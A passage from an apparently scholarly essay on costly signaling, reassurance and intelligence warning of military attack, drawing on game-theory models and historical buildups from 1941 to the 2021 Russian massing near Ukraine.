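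In this example, the chance of war is 19% before observers see the challenger's move and 30% after they see it mobilize. Mobilization precedes every war but also 56% of peaceful outcomes, so its likelihood ratio for war is only 1.8. The size of the mobilization is far more informative, though in an unexpected direction, since the small mobilizations all end in war and the large ones all end in peace.

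This pattern does not always hold. If war would harm the defender little enough, no challenger finds it worthwhile to force a concession, and the challengers that care most about the territory are the most likely to attack. More generally, the force needed to frighten a defender into giving way may be larger than the force needed to fight it. Slantchev concluded that a crisis that ends peacefully may involve more mobilization than one that ends in war. This fits poorly with Grabo's view of extraordinary buildups, because a state may mobilize overwhelming force to avoid having to use it.

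The defender in the example understands the challenger's signal, but the signal comes too late to prevent war. Each challenger that is willing to fight mobilizes by a slightly different amount, so the defender can work out exactly how much that challenger values the territory and knows that resisting means war. By then the defender has spent its 25, and resisting is still better for it than giving way. If it had known from the start that the challenger valued the territory at 50, it would have spent about 37, and the challenger would not have mobilized.

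Slantchev's model also allows bluffing. In a second example, the challenger's cost of fighting rises from 1 to 35, so the defender expects less trouble and spends only 7. Every challenger that values the territory above 33 mobilizes 33, and the defender gives way. About 13% of the challengers that mobilize are bluffers who would have backed down if the defender had resisted. The defender knows this but gives way because the other 87% would fight. It could have deterred all the bluffers by spending more at the outset, but the extra spending would have outweighed the benefit.

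### Two more kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that sunk costs and tied hands differ in two respects, when the sender pays and whether the payment depends on what it does next. Combining these gives two more kinds of signal:

| | Cost is fixed | Cost depends on whether the sender carries out its threat |
|---|---|---|
| Sender pays now | Sunk costs, such as building a nuclear base in an ally's country | Reducible costs, such as moving civilians away from a likely war zone |
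| Sender pays later | Installment costs, such as guarding and staffing the base | Tied-hands costs, such as the penalty for breaking a public vow |

A weakness of installment costs is that the sender may stop paying them. Reducible costs, which a state recovers at least in part if it fights, are more interesting to anyone watching a buildup. Evacuating civilians is a pure loss for a government that intends to back down, but a government that goes to war benefits from having done it, even if the evacuation doesn't affect the outcome on the battlefield.

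Quek's best case comes from the Cuban missile crisis. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba, he also said that the families of American personnel had left the base at Guantanamo. A few days later, Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev saw the report just before he wrote his letter of 26 October proposing a settlement. He also had other alarming reports, including one that American forces had gone to a higher state of alert, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of the hospital report.

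This reasoning may explain why field hospitals might reveal more about intent than troops do, as in the imaginary crises at the start. A state that wants to coerce its neighbor needs visible troops, but it needs hospital beds only if it may have to fight. Hospitals would lose some of this advantage once a bluffer learned that its rival was counting beds, because beds are cheap.

### Resolve is not a plan to attack

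What the models of coercion reveal is resolve. As in the Cuban crisis, whether a resolved state attacks depends on what its rival does.

The opening example shows that a state can prove its resolve without going on to attack. When mobilizing costs 50, the neighbor learns for certain that it faces a resolved state and gives up the province, so no war follows. An observer who took the mobilization as a forecast of war would be wrong in every case. The mobilization also doesn't reveal why the state wants the province. A security seeker might value it at 100 because invaders have always come through it, and a greedy state might value it just as highly for its mines.

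A government that has already decided on a surprise attack would prefer to hide its preparations or make them look like an exercise, because proving its resolve might lead its victim to mobilize too. These models mostly leave out such a government, because both sides in them see every mobilization. In *Military Threats*, a later book, Slantchev emphasizes the need to distinguish moves that are a prelude to war from moves meant to influence an opponent, and warns that the two may look much the same.

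Even a coercer has to convey restraint as well as a willingness to fight. Schelling observed that a threat to shoot someone unless they stop also contains a promise not to shoot if they do stop. If the target doubts the promise, it has no reason to give way. Massed troops can make the threat more believable but the promise less believable, because the same troops could still attack after the target concedes.

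### Signaling restraint

Coercive bargaining is an attempt to win concessions by convincing a rival that one is willing to fight. Spending money can help convince the rival of this, but it often fails to reassure.

Suppose that being trusted is worth 50 to a security seeker, which would save on arms, and 90 to a greedy state, which would save as much and could also exploit the trust. If each could gain trust by giving up 40, both would do it. If trust required giving up 60, only the greedy state would be willing, so the rival would take the sacrifice as a sign of greed and neither state would make it. No sacrifice that is equal for both can identify the security seeker, because the greedy state would also make any sacrifice that the security seeker would. An equal sacrifice worked in the dispute over the province because the resolved state valued the prize more than the bluffer did, whereas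 here the greedy state values it more.

To reveal intent, a move therefore has to hurt a greedy state more than a security seeker. A security seeker might lose 10 by giving up offensive forces, because it never meant to use them, while a greedy state might lose 100, because its plans depend on them. The security seeker then has a net gain of 40 from disarming, and the greedy state would have a net loss of 10 from imitating it.

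Andrew Kydd turned this idea into the standard model of reassurance. Two states interact twice, and neither knows whether the other is greedy. The first round is a trial at lower stakes, and each state sees what the other did before deciding whether to cooperate in the second. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) shows that reassurance can work if trustworthy states are willing to take more risk for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Kydd applied the argument to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to end the Cold War.

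*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out the model with simple payoffs. A security seeker gets 2 if both sides cooperate and 1 if it exploits its rival. For a greedy state, these two payoffs are reversed. Either type loses 1 if its rival exploits it and gets 0 if neither side cooperates. Suppose the first round has half the stakes of the second, and each state thinks there is only a 20% chance that the other is a security seeker.

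A security seeker that cooperates in the first round has a 20% chance of meeting another security seeker, in which case it gains 1 in that round and 2 in the second, and an 80% chance of meeting a greedy state, in which case it loses 0.5. On average it gains 0.2, compared with 0.1 if it refuses to cooperate. A greedy state gains 0.2 on average if it exploits its rival at once, but only 0.1 if it pretends to be friendly and betrays its rival in the second round. The security seeker therefore cooperates and the greedy state does not, so one round is enough to tell them apart.

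The stakes have to be right. If they are too low, a greedy state will sacrifice the first round in order to win the second. If they are too high, a frightened security seeker will not take the risk. Kydd found that a suitable level always exists, however little the two sides trust each other. With these payoffs, the range is:

| Chance that the rival is a security seeker | First-round stakes that separate the types, as a share of the second round |
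|---|---|
| 20% | 40% to 67% |
| 10% | 20% to 25% |
| 5% | 10% to 11.1% |
| 1% | 2.00% to 2.04% |

Kydd's result is correct, but when states are very distrustful, the range of concessions that work becomes too narrow to be of much practical use. No foreign ministry could design a concession worth between 2.00% and 2.04% of a later agreement. Greedy states may cooperate too if the concession is too small, and nobody cooperates if it is too large. The result is much more encouraging for moderately suspicious rivals. Adding more rounds might help, since each success would raise trust and widen the next range.

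### Why reassurance is harder

In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) gives three reasons why states find it harder to reassure a rival than to show resolve. One is that power shifts. A rising state that is still weak has to behave well whatever its aims, and good behavior keeps stronger states from trying to stop its rise. In the disarmament example, a greedy state lost 100 by giving up offensive forces. If it is too weak to use them for another ten years and could rebuild them by then, it might lose only 40. It would accept that loss for trust worth 90, so a rival would learn nothing from its disarmament.

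Yoder thinks American observers found China so hard to judge in the early 2000s because, although it had shown no significant wish to overturn the existing order, it would have had good reason to wait even if it had wanted to. A rising state is easier to believe when it threatens to fight. It would do better to delay a conflict until it is stronger, so if it were only bluffing, it would be inclined to back down for now.

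A state that seeks only security may also need its offensive forces against other enemies. Giving them up lowers its payoff by only 10 if it has no other enemies, but might lower it by 60 if a third country threatens it. That loss is more than the trust is worth, so the state will keep its forces, just as a greedy state would. A resolved state doesn't have this problem, because the troops it mobilizes to show resolve also make it safer. Public promises are also less useful for reassurance than for showing resolve, since voters are more likely to punish a leader for retreating from a threat than for going back on a concession to an adversary.

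This part of the argument compares the signals that scholars have described, and they may have overlooked some ways to reassure a rival without sacrificing much. Yoder also acknowledges that how often states use each kind of signal is an empirical question. But the asymmetry is plausible, because military restraint usually leaves a state with less protection and mobilization usually leaves it with more.

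An observer may still not know which issue is driving a rival's behavior. China's claims in the South China Sea could be about natural resources, national identity, regional military power or control of shipping. The United States would have little to fear from the first two motives but much to fear from the others. A state that wants to reassure its rivals has reason to claim a harmless motive whether or not it is the true one. Nazi Germany, for example, said in the 1930s that it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans.

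Hostile behavior can also mislead. In the late nineteenth century, the United States quarreled with Britain over several issues in the Western Hemisphere, but once those were settled in America's favor, the two countries' remaining aims were largely compatible. In coercive bargaining, by contrast, a state usually gains by being honest about its priorities. During the 1960s, the United States admitted that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin easier to believe.

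Yoder disputes Rosato's claim that reassurance is effectively impossible. A declining power could maintain limited containment however well the rising state behaves, which would leave a greedy state with less to gain by pretending to be harmless. Or it could withdraw from a region and watch what the rising state does with its new freedom. But unconditional containment also punishes a harmless rising state, and withdrawal may give a greedy one part of what it wants.

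### What the models assume

All these results require the observer to know roughly what a move would cost each type of sender. If the neighbor thinks mobilizing costs 20 when it costs 50, it will dismiss a genuine signal of resolve. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will give up a province to a bluffer. Governments have to estimate a rival's costs from the same uncertain intelligence they use to count its troops.

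The models also treat each state as a single rational actor. In his book, Slantchev defends this by arguing that a small group of senior people usually makes the decisions in a crisis. He accepts that leaders make mistakes, but finds it hard to believe that the mistakes are systematic, because leaders would notice and correct them. This defense fits the security dilemma poorly, because Jervis described a bias in which states underestimate how threatening they look, and that bias would not cancel out over many crises as random errors might.

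Some game theory models include misperception. In the analysis by Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict. This is discouraging for governments watching each other's armies, because a government can hardly correct a misreading that it does not know its rival has made.

Slantchev's model has only two states and one encounter, but a real government may send troops mainly to impress an ally or to protect its reputation for the next crisis. The model also leaves only the defender uncertain. Slantchev suspects that this is why nobody ever calls a bluff in it, because a challenger unsure of the defender might bluff against one that was ready to resist.

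Besides the outcomes in which states build trust, Kydd's model has an equilibrium, possible at every level of trust, in which nobody ever cooperates. Kydd sets it aside as unrealistic because two states that trust each other enough would both prefer to cooperate. That is reasonable for states with some habit of working together, although even in the laboratory people cooperated less than the model predicts. But two governments with a long record of hostility could stay in the equilibrium without cooperation indefinitely, each withholding a first concession because it expects the other to accept it and keep arming.

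## How warning analysts read military preparations

Intelligence services have to detect a rival's mobilization from fragments that arrive late and out of order, whereas game theorists usually assume that a state can see it. American agencies developed a method for detecting it, called indications and warning, early in the Cold War, because they had learned from Pearl Harbor that a war could start without an ultimatum or a declaration. Grabo wrote what she believed was the first textbook on the method, for classified use, in the early 1970s.

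### From a list of steps to a judgment

An analyst begins by listing what the rival would have to do before attacking. Any army must at least supply its forces, move or alert them, and send out the order. To find further steps, the analyst studies the rival's doctrine, laws and conduct in recent crises. For example, if the law lets the government recall reservists for no more than three months in peacetime and it keeps them longer, it may have passed a secret wartime decree.

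The analyst then breaks these steps into indicators that someone could look for. "Mobilization" is too vague to help an attaché driving past a barracks, so a list might divide it into a dozen actions. Grabo uses "indication" only for evidence that the rival is taking one of the steps. American lists once sorted the steps by how long before an attack they should occur, but analysts gave this up because rivals did not keep to the timetable. In 1956 the Soviet army took only a few days to prepare to crush the Hungarian revolt, while in 1968 some units stood ready on the Czechoslovak border for months.

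Analysts use the list to watch for departures from normal activity. Grabo estimated that things are normal about 95% of the time. Analysts who report every day that nothing unusual is happening will therefore usually be right, even with no current information, and a long run of correct reports does not prove that they would notice a change. Analysts also have to distinguish a step the rival has not taken from one that nobody was in a position to see, so a report of "no mobilization" is reassuring only if somebody has checked the reserve depots.

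Finally, analysts weigh the evidence together. Grabo recommended a chronology that enters each item under the date it happened, not the date the report came in. A change in propaganda and a secret call-up of reservists may turn out to have begun in the same week, which would suggest a single decision behind both. The analyst also asks whether each item is a likely step toward war, toward something short of war, or toward neither. Merely ticking items off a list, Grabo wrote, "has never produced warning." For the overall judgment she proposed five questions:

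1. Is the leadership committed to the objective?
2. Could force achieve it, at least in part?
3. Does the rival have enough force to succeed, or is it building up to that point?
4. Have the alternatives to force run out?
5. Are the risks tolerable?

If the answer to all five questions is yes, an attack is likely, and each no makes it less likely. Grabo answered yes to all five for the invasion of Czechoslovakia. For the Soviet border dispute with China in 1969, which did not lead to a Soviet invasion, she gave a clear yes only to the first. She knew how both crises had ended, so they don't test the method. She also acknowledged that the questions would not have led analysts to predict the Soviet missiles in Cuba, because the risk looked far too high. The rival acts on its own view of its chances, alternatives and risks, which an outsider can only estimate.

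The approach has continued since the Cold War. *Combating Surprise*, a 2022 article by Batchelder in a CIA journal, proposes a technique for mapping the steps that must come before an event. The American joint doctrine that Schaub reviewed in 2009 also instructed analysts to look for specific signs of imminent action and to take the risk of predicting the enemy's intentions. Schaub complained that it gave them little guidance on how to do so.

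### Which preparations are most diagnostic

The preparations for an attack differ widely in how diagnostic they are.

| Preparation | Why it may point to an attack | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Troops near the border | A ground attack needs them | So do coercion, deterrence and exercises |
| Supplies and transport | They are costly, and a show of force needs far less | A coercer who is ready to fight needs them too |
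| Medical supplies and staff | Combat multiplies the need for them | They are cheap to stage for a watching rival |
| Ammunition issued to units | This is often one of the last steps | It is hard to see, and commanders can take it back |
| Command posts | Wartime headquarters take over from peacetime ones | Staffs also rehearse this in exercises |
| Reserve call-ups | They take workers and trucks out of the economy | A frightened defender calls up reserves too |
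| Time in the field | Reservists and borrowed trucks cannot stay indefinitely | The force may go home instead of attacking |

Grabo thought logistics was the best guide to intent, if analysts could see enough of it. In 1968 the Soviet Union took trucks and drivers from civilian work at the height of the harvest and used them to shuttle supplies to forward bases. Grabo saw no conceivable need for the supplies except an invasion, whereas the combat divisions could have been meant to put pressure on Prague.

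Supplies can also help show when an army will be ready. During the Second World War, Japanese intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would need at least 100 days of military traffic on the Trans-Siberian Railway before it could attack Manchuria. By late July 1945, the trains were carrying almost nothing but supplies and support troops. The Japanese concluded that the combat forces were in place and that an attack could come at any time after 1 August. It came on the night of 8 August, without further warning.

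Medical preparations can be even more specific. An army about to fight needs more doctors, more blood and different drugs, and a large purchase of malaria medicine may suggest where it is going. Some analysts thought their profession had neglected this evidence.

Reserve call-ups are informative but easy for a closed society to hide. According to Grabo, American intelligence was often more likely to notice one submarine moving than half a million men joining the army. It missed the Soviet call-up of May 1968 and recognized the larger one in July mainly because Moscow announced it.

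How long a force can stay in the field roughly limits how long its leaders can put off a decision. In 1968, Soviet commanders had borrowed their trucks from farms and would have had to house their troops through the winter if they waited. This made a decision by autumn more likely, but did not determine what it would be.

Grabo also listed steps that she thought no state would take for defense or as a precaution, such as sending interpreters and interrogators to front-line units, laying mines in sea approaches, moving civilians away from the border, and releasing nuclear or chemical weapons to field commanders. She overstated the case, because a government that expected an invasion might do all of them. These steps are good evidence that a government expects to fight, but weaker evidence that it plans to start the war.

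Her main test for telling attack from defense was whether the ground forces exceeded what the area's defense could reasonably require. If they did, stronger air defenses and civil defense drills were probably the country's preparations for retaliation against its own attack. China showed little concern about such measures over the summer, then rushed them through shortly before it intervened in Korea. But the test depends on an outsider's estimate of what defense reasonably requires, and Jervis warned that such estimates are often too low.

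Some analysts have argued that a rival who prepares far more than it needs must be bluffing. Grabo called this reasoning "the death of warning." The largest mobilizations in Slantchev's first example all end in peace, but only because the defender gives way; a defender who dismissed the buildup as a bluff would face war. Grabo was right to treat massive preparations as dangerous, but she went too far when she said that Moscow could never have needed so large a force just to pressure Prague.

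### What each kind of source adds

Satellite images are best for spotting heavy equipment in open country and much worse for finding lightly armed troops in forests or mountains. In the week before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, TRT World reported on commercial images of at least 50 newly arrived helicopters in Belarus, along with tanks and support equipment near the Ukrainian border. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, who studies such images, said that identifying a unit and what it is doing "takes a lot more intel." President Biden had just announced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, a decision that images of equipment could not have revealed.

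Intercepted communications may reveal which headquarters is giving orders to which units, and sometimes what the orders are. Even when analysts cannot read the messages, a surge in traffic suggests that senior staffs are unusually busy. An attacker who knows this will restrict radio use, though a sudden silence is also unusual.

A well-placed human source can report the decision itself. Prisoners and captured documents in Vietnam and Laos sometimes described the communist forces' plans for a whole season. Low-level sources can also be useful. In late July 1968, tourists and other travelers in Poland reported heavy Soviet troop movements at several border crossings within about three days of the first troops' arrival. The travelers could not identify the units, and even the most worried analysts did not guess that Poland held 11 or 12 Soviet divisions instead of the usual two.

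Governments also announce some preparations. In 1965 North Vietnam was publicly calling for recruits, but many American analysts dismissed this as propaganda and would concede only that its forces had grown slightly. Warning analysts thought the forces might have doubled, and a year later their colleagues agreed.

Warning analysts and specialists in order of battle, the record of an army's units, strengths and locations, have long disagreed over how much proof to require. The specialists normally do not move a unit on the map until they can identify it. Warning analysts assume that whatever they can prove is only part of what is happening. In the summer of 1950, numerous reports described Chinese troops traveling north, but the specialists did not accept until about 1 October that large forces had reached Manchuria. Grabo, herself a warning analyst, thought this delayed the warning by at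 least six weeks. Her examples are cases in which the warning analysts were right, and she gave no count of the occasions when waiting for proof prevented a false alarm.

### Planning from capabilities or from intentions

The field commander's rule of preparing for whatever the enemy could do also makes sense for a government whose rival can change its mind faster than the government can raise an army. In Korea in 1950, American and allied forces advanced toward the Chinese border without preparing for a Chinese attack, because their leaders presumed China did not intend one. Grabo directly blamed this reliance on presumed intentions for the near disaster that followed.

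According to Schaub, American planners during the Cold War estimated Soviet intent by imagining the worst use of Soviet capabilities. This method risks needless provocation and ignores the rival's reasons for using force. Schaub distinguishes leaders who use force to change what foreigners do from leaders who use it mainly to win support at home. A foreign threat that deters the first kind of leader might help the second win that support.

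Worst-case planning can also prepare a country for the wrong war. In *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, Kofman (2020) criticized American planners for deducing Russian and Chinese strategies from the weapons those countries own. Their war games had Russia conquering the Baltic states or seizing the land between Lithuania and Poland, although nobody could say what Moscow would gain. He pointed out that since 1945, states that seized territory and hoped to avoid a war have mostly taken small, disputed areas, and that wholesale conquest has been very rare. Russia's attempt to take Kyiv in 2022 is only partial evidence against him, because Ukraine was not a NATO member and Russia already had a territorial dispute with it.

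Grabo was relaxed about overestimates, and wrote that the great exaggeration of Soviet missile strength in the late 1950s had caused no real harm. Anyone who takes the security dilemma seriously should doubt this, because a government that overestimates its rival's missiles has a reason to build more of its own.

She wanted analysts to keep the possibility of attack in mind without assuming the worst, and to look for evidence against an attack as well as for it. A government can likewise take precautions against an attack without assuming one will come. Kofman's example is Sweden, which put a small force on the island of Gotland. An attacker would have to fight for the island, but the garrison poses little threat to Russia. Such a precaution is worth taking even if an attack is unlikely, but a government needs much better evidence of intent before it makes a counter-deployment that could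 be used to start an invasion.

### How an attacker defeats the list

An attacker that knows what its rival is watching for can hide some preparations, disguise others and fake a few more. *Surprise, Deception, Denial and Warning* (2013), an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, treats this as mainly a psychological problem, because deception exploits the beliefs people use to fill gaps in their knowledge.

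The simplest way to disguise preparations for an attack is to call them an exercise. Indicator lists include both a rise in training and a sudden stop, which can be confusing because the two signs appear at different stages. Months before an attack, specialized training may reveal what operation an army has in mind. Once a real alert begins, routine training usually ends and units return to base, so a report that things look quiet may be a bad sign. A genuine exercise temporarily makes an army less ready to fight, because it commits troops and supplies elsewhere. Analysts can therefore check whether troops are really training and whether the supplies exceed what training needs. It is a mistake to simply believe the official explanation, as happened in American reports on the Soviet "exercises" of 1968. Even a genuine exercise can leave troops in a good position to attack when it ends.

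Analysts who compare current military activity with normal activity can miss a gradual buildup. If a force grows by 5% a month, it will be 80% larger after a year, but an analyst who compares each month with the last will never see a large change. A slow buildup also lacks the urgency that Grabo considered typical of preparations for war. Analysts can detect slow growth more easily by comparing the force with its size on a fixed date, but they will still find it hard to tell a patient attacker from a state strengthening itself for the long term.

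False evidence is most effective when it concerns something the attacker can easily change. Moving an army takes weeks, but a commander can postpone an attack with a few hours' notice, so a false date is easy to plant. Deception is risky for the attacker, though, because the rival may discover it. Grabo counted proof of active deception, as opposed to ordinary secrecy, among the strongest signs of a coming attack. A state that is bluffing wants to look ready to attack, so it may want its rival to overhear an order to advance.

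Even without deception, evidence often becomes scarcer just before an attack. The big movements are over by then, leaving mostly inspections, meetings, ammunition and the final order. Officials who expect the signs to become clearer may wait too long. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an Army War College article, describes American officers who argued for more than 90 minutes about what an unmistakable sign of war would be and could not agree on one.

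### Repeated alarms and the warning paradox

In 1978 the political scientist Richard Betts described how a more sensitive warning system produces more false alarms, which make officials less responsive. A warning that is early rather than false can have the same effect. In October 1969 American analysts began forecasting a North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos. They repeated the forecast for eight weeks, then dropped it because readers had begun to question it, although the analysts still believed it. They renewed the warning in January, and the offensive came in mid-February.

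Some loss of confidence is reasonable when a predicted attack date passes quietly. Grabo cites a count of 162 attacks with a planned date, of which about 51% began on time, 5% early and 44% late. If an observer thinks a report of a planned attack has an even chance of being true, that estimate should fall to about 31% after the date passes, because 44% of real attacks would also have missed it. A second missed date would lower it to about 16% if the delays are independent. That is still far from zero, and the calculation leaves out any evidence that the buildup is continuing. American analysts became less worried when Soviet troops did not invade Czechoslovakia in the first days of August 1968, even though the force was still growing.

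A correct warning can also prevent the attack it predicts. If the defender mobilizes, an attacker relying on surprise may call off the operation, and the warning then looks like a false alarm. This is known in American doctrine as the paradox of warning. According to Grabo, commanders have moved the date of an attack simply because they suspected the enemy had learned it, so some have plausibly cancelled attacks for the same reason.

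The paradox distorts the record governments learn from, because alarms that prevent attacks look false. Suppose an intelligence service raises 20 alarms, and in 10 of these cases the rival would attack if nobody responded. The government responds every time, and six of the 10 attackers give up. Only four attacks follow, so the alarms appear to be right 20% of the time when they were right 50% of the time. A government that responds only when it thinks the chance of attack is at least 30% would then ignore the service's next alarms, and half of them would be followed by an attack.

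Analysts can use the same argument to excuse any false alarm, by claiming that the response deterred an attack. Without the rival's records, they usually cannot tell a deterred attack from one that nobody planned. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that the results of warning lie on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. This is a fairer way to judge a forecast that was right about the attack but wrong about the date. It helps less when no attack comes, because the observer still does not know what the rival would have done without the response.

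The uncertainty also affects the indicator lists. Grabo preferred to base them on crises that ended in war, because when a crisis fades, nobody can be sure which preparations were real. This is a good way to learn what attackers do, but it leaves out the armies that massed and then went home. Analysts need those cases too in order to estimate a likelihood ratio.

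## Buildups that ended in attack

In the five cases below, observers saw much of the buildup before the attack, but many believed it had another purpose. Because all five ended in attack, they cannot show how often that belief is right. They are more useful for working out what evidence could have distinguished between the explanations, and whether anyone had it in time.

### Germany and the Soviet Union, 1941

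In the first half of 1941 Germany moved some three million soldiers to the Soviet border, although the two countries had signed a non-aggression pact less than two years earlier. Greenspan writes in a History.com article that Soviet railway workers saw huge numbers of soldiers traveling east. A Soviet source in Berlin reported early in the year that Germany had decided on war, and captured saboteurs told border guards much the same. Starting in March, the British followed the troop movements by decrypting German messages.

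The German high command could not hide an army of that size, so it supplied other reasons for the army to be there. Ziemke's *Stalin Deceived* describes two sham operations that began in February, Shark and Harpoon, which imitated preparations for invading Britain from France and Norway. Someone who fell for them could wrongly conclude that Hitler was still choosing between Britain and the Soviet Union, or that he had chosen Britain and the divisions in the east were a feint or a guard for Germany's rear. Each explanation made the buildup less alarming, so the deception could work even on someone who had not settled on one.

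Stalin was sure that Hitler would finish with Britain first, according to the CIA's review of *What Stalin Knew*. He also came to believe that the German troops on the Soviet border were there to extort concessions, and that Hitler would present an ultimatum before attacking. German disinformation encouraged this belief by filling Soviet intelligence reports with predictions of both war and blackmail, according to a history on the website Weapons and Warfare. If blackmail was coming, war might be avoidable. The theory was plausible because Hitler had gained Austria and the Czech borderlands in 1938 by threatening force. British analysts also wondered whether Hitler was putting pressure on Stalin in secret negotiations, or whether the troops had something to do with the fighting in Yugoslavia and Greece, according to War History Online's *A Terrible Mistake*.

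Backing an ultimatum takes the same troops, roads and fuel as an attack, so counting divisions could not show which one Germany was planning. The best evidence against the ultimatum theory was that Germany had made no demands. A state gains little from a threat until its target knows what to concede, and the British had found no sign of a quarrel between Berlin and Moscow. But Stalin could assume that the demands would come once the German army was ready, and only the attack itself could disprove that assumption.

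Even precise warnings were of limited help to Stalin. Greenspan mentions a count of at least 47 Soviet intelligence reports in the last ten days before the invasion that gave its date exactly or almost exactly. But the interview *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion* quotes the historian Kirill Anderson as saying that Stalin had already received many warnings with different dates, and that his own services sometimes contradicted each other. Some of the 47 reports probably also repeated one another. Stalin was right that his intelligence contained disinformation, but he could not tell which parts were false, and he dismissed whatever he did not want to believe as disinformation.

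Stalin also tried hard not to provoke Germany. Soviet forces let German reconnaissance planes fly deep into the country, partly to show that the Soviet Union was not about to attack. The restraint did not change Hitler's plans, and the flights helped him prepare. Germany attacked on 22 June without an ultimatum and destroyed more than a thousand Soviet aircraft on the first day.

### Egypt and Syria, 1973

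Egypt and Syria prepared their attack on Israel within sight of Israeli positions. In the days before the attack, Israeli aerial photographs showed 850 Syrian tanks deployed forward near the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967. Six months earlier there had been 250. Syria also had 31 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles there, up from 2 in May. These counts come from an unnamed account that a reader quotes on Hypothesis, a website for annotating texts. On 1 October Egypt began a major exercise along the Suez Canal, and the Egyptian press announced that it would end on the 7th.

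Israeli military intelligence accepted that explanation for the Egyptian troops. It could attribute the Syrian deployment to fear, because Israel had shot down a dozen Syrian planes in September. Aryeh Shalev, who led its research, told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the risk of war was low and reminded her that his service had been right in May. Both Arab armies had seemed to be preparing for war that spring. Military intelligence had doubted it, the army had taken expensive precautions anyway, and no attack came. The precautions might have deterred an attack, but the doubters' reputation improved. The comparison with May was also poor because the Syrian force had since grown much larger.

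The low estimate rested on an assumption, which Israelis came to call the "conception," that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* questions whether this assumption caused the surprise, an idea it traces to the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry. It rightly notes that planners cannot work without assumptions. They can still ask, however, what would make an assumption obsolete.

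Egypt did need better aircraft to win a full-scale war, but it was planning a limited one. BESA Center's *The Yom Kippur War* explains that President Anwar Sadat knew his army was inferior to Israel's air and armored forces and planned around this weakness. Egyptian troops would cross the canal and hold a strip of the far bank under the cover of their own anti-aircraft missiles. These missiles, which Jervis used to show how a defensive weapon can support an attack, also made the Israeli assumption out of date.

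Using declassified records and interviews, Rezk found in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'* that British and American intelligence understood Sadat's intentions very well, and that misjudging Egypt's military capability was the more important mistake. This challenges the usual account that outsiders could not understand why Sadat would start a war he was bound to lose. Her finding does not clear Israeli intelligence, which had its own evidence and theory. But it suggests that capability and intention are hard to assess separately, because an observer who thinks an attack would fail will want much stronger evidence that anyone intends one.

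Israel had a secret listening system, called the "special means," that might have distinguished an exercise from an attack. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), only Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, could order it turned on. Several officers begged him to do so, because they remembered that the Soviet Union had used an exercise as cover for invading Czechoslovakia. He refused until the morning of 6 October, so nobody knows what the system would have picked up before then. Meanwhile, Defense Minister Moshe Dayan and the chief of staff, David Elazar, were reassured because they believed that the system was on and had picked up nothing.

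Other signs were hard to reconcile with an exercise. Soviet families began leaving both Arab countries on about 4 October. The next day, military intelligence circulated a long list of Egyptian and Syrian preparations, and five of its six senior analysts on the two countries thought war highly likely or certain. Israel's leaders did not know the analysts' views because they saw only the service's official estimate. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two o'clock the following afternoon, a day before the exercise was due to end.

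### Iraq and Kuwait, 1990

On 16 July 1990 Pat Lang, an officer at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, saw in satellite photographs that Iraqi troops were gathering north of Kuwait, according to The Friday Times' *Gulf War Log* (2022). Iraq was quarreling with Kuwait over oil production and debts, but Arab governments told Washington that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. According to a diplomat's recollection in ADST's *A Bum Rap for April Glaspie* (2016), Saddam assured both the Egyptian president and the American ambassador in late July that he would take no military action while diplomacy continued. Iraq's pressure also seemed to be working, because on 27 July OPEC agreed to raise its target oil price, as Iraq wanted.

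Three days before the invasion, Lang argued that the force was too large for a bluff, so Saddam must intend to use it. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, regarded this as a personal opinion. According to Bob Woodward's *The Commanders*, Powell noted that Iraq still had too few communications and munitions in place, and no aircraft ready to support the ground forces.

Lang was right, but Powell had the better method. Slantchev's model shows that size alone could not rule out a bluff. But Iraq could leave the steps Powell was waiting for until very late, and it hardly needed all of them against so small a neighbor. According to a chronology in GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon archive on the war, Iraq switched on its air defense radars on 29 July. On 1 August, Lang sent a flash warning of an attack that night or the next morning. Talks between Iraq and Kuwait broke down the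 same day, so Saddam's promise no longer bound him. Iraq invaded on 2 August.

Saddam Hussein may have invaded Kuwait partly out of fear. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023) describes the intelligence reports he received of a coming Israeli attack and his suspicion that the United States wanted control of the Persian Gulf's oil. An analyst who knew this might have expected him to defend Iraq rather than seize Kuwait.

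### Russia and Ukraine: the visible buildup

Russia massed troops near Ukraine twice in 2021. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) cites Ukrainian estimates of as many as 80,000 troops in April. Moscow called the deployment a surprise inspection in response to aggressive moves by NATO. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a reconstruction for the US Army War College, reports that Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, thought President Vladimir Putin was considering some military action, possibly a limited incursion. President Biden met Putin in Geneva in June, and the White House believed the crisis was over. Many of the troops had gone home by then, but they had left equipment behind, which made it quicker to return.

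In July Putin published a long essay describing Russians, Ukrainians and Belarusians as one nation. In September Russia held its Zapad exercise with Belarus, and some important units stayed in Belarus afterwards with large stocks of ammunition. By early November Russia again had 90,000 troops near the border and was sending more, according to OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022). On 3 December *The Washington Post* published a map and satellite photographs from American officials. About 50 battalion tactical groups, the Russian army's main combat formations, were already in place, and the officials expected that to rise to as many as 100, with 175,000 troops.

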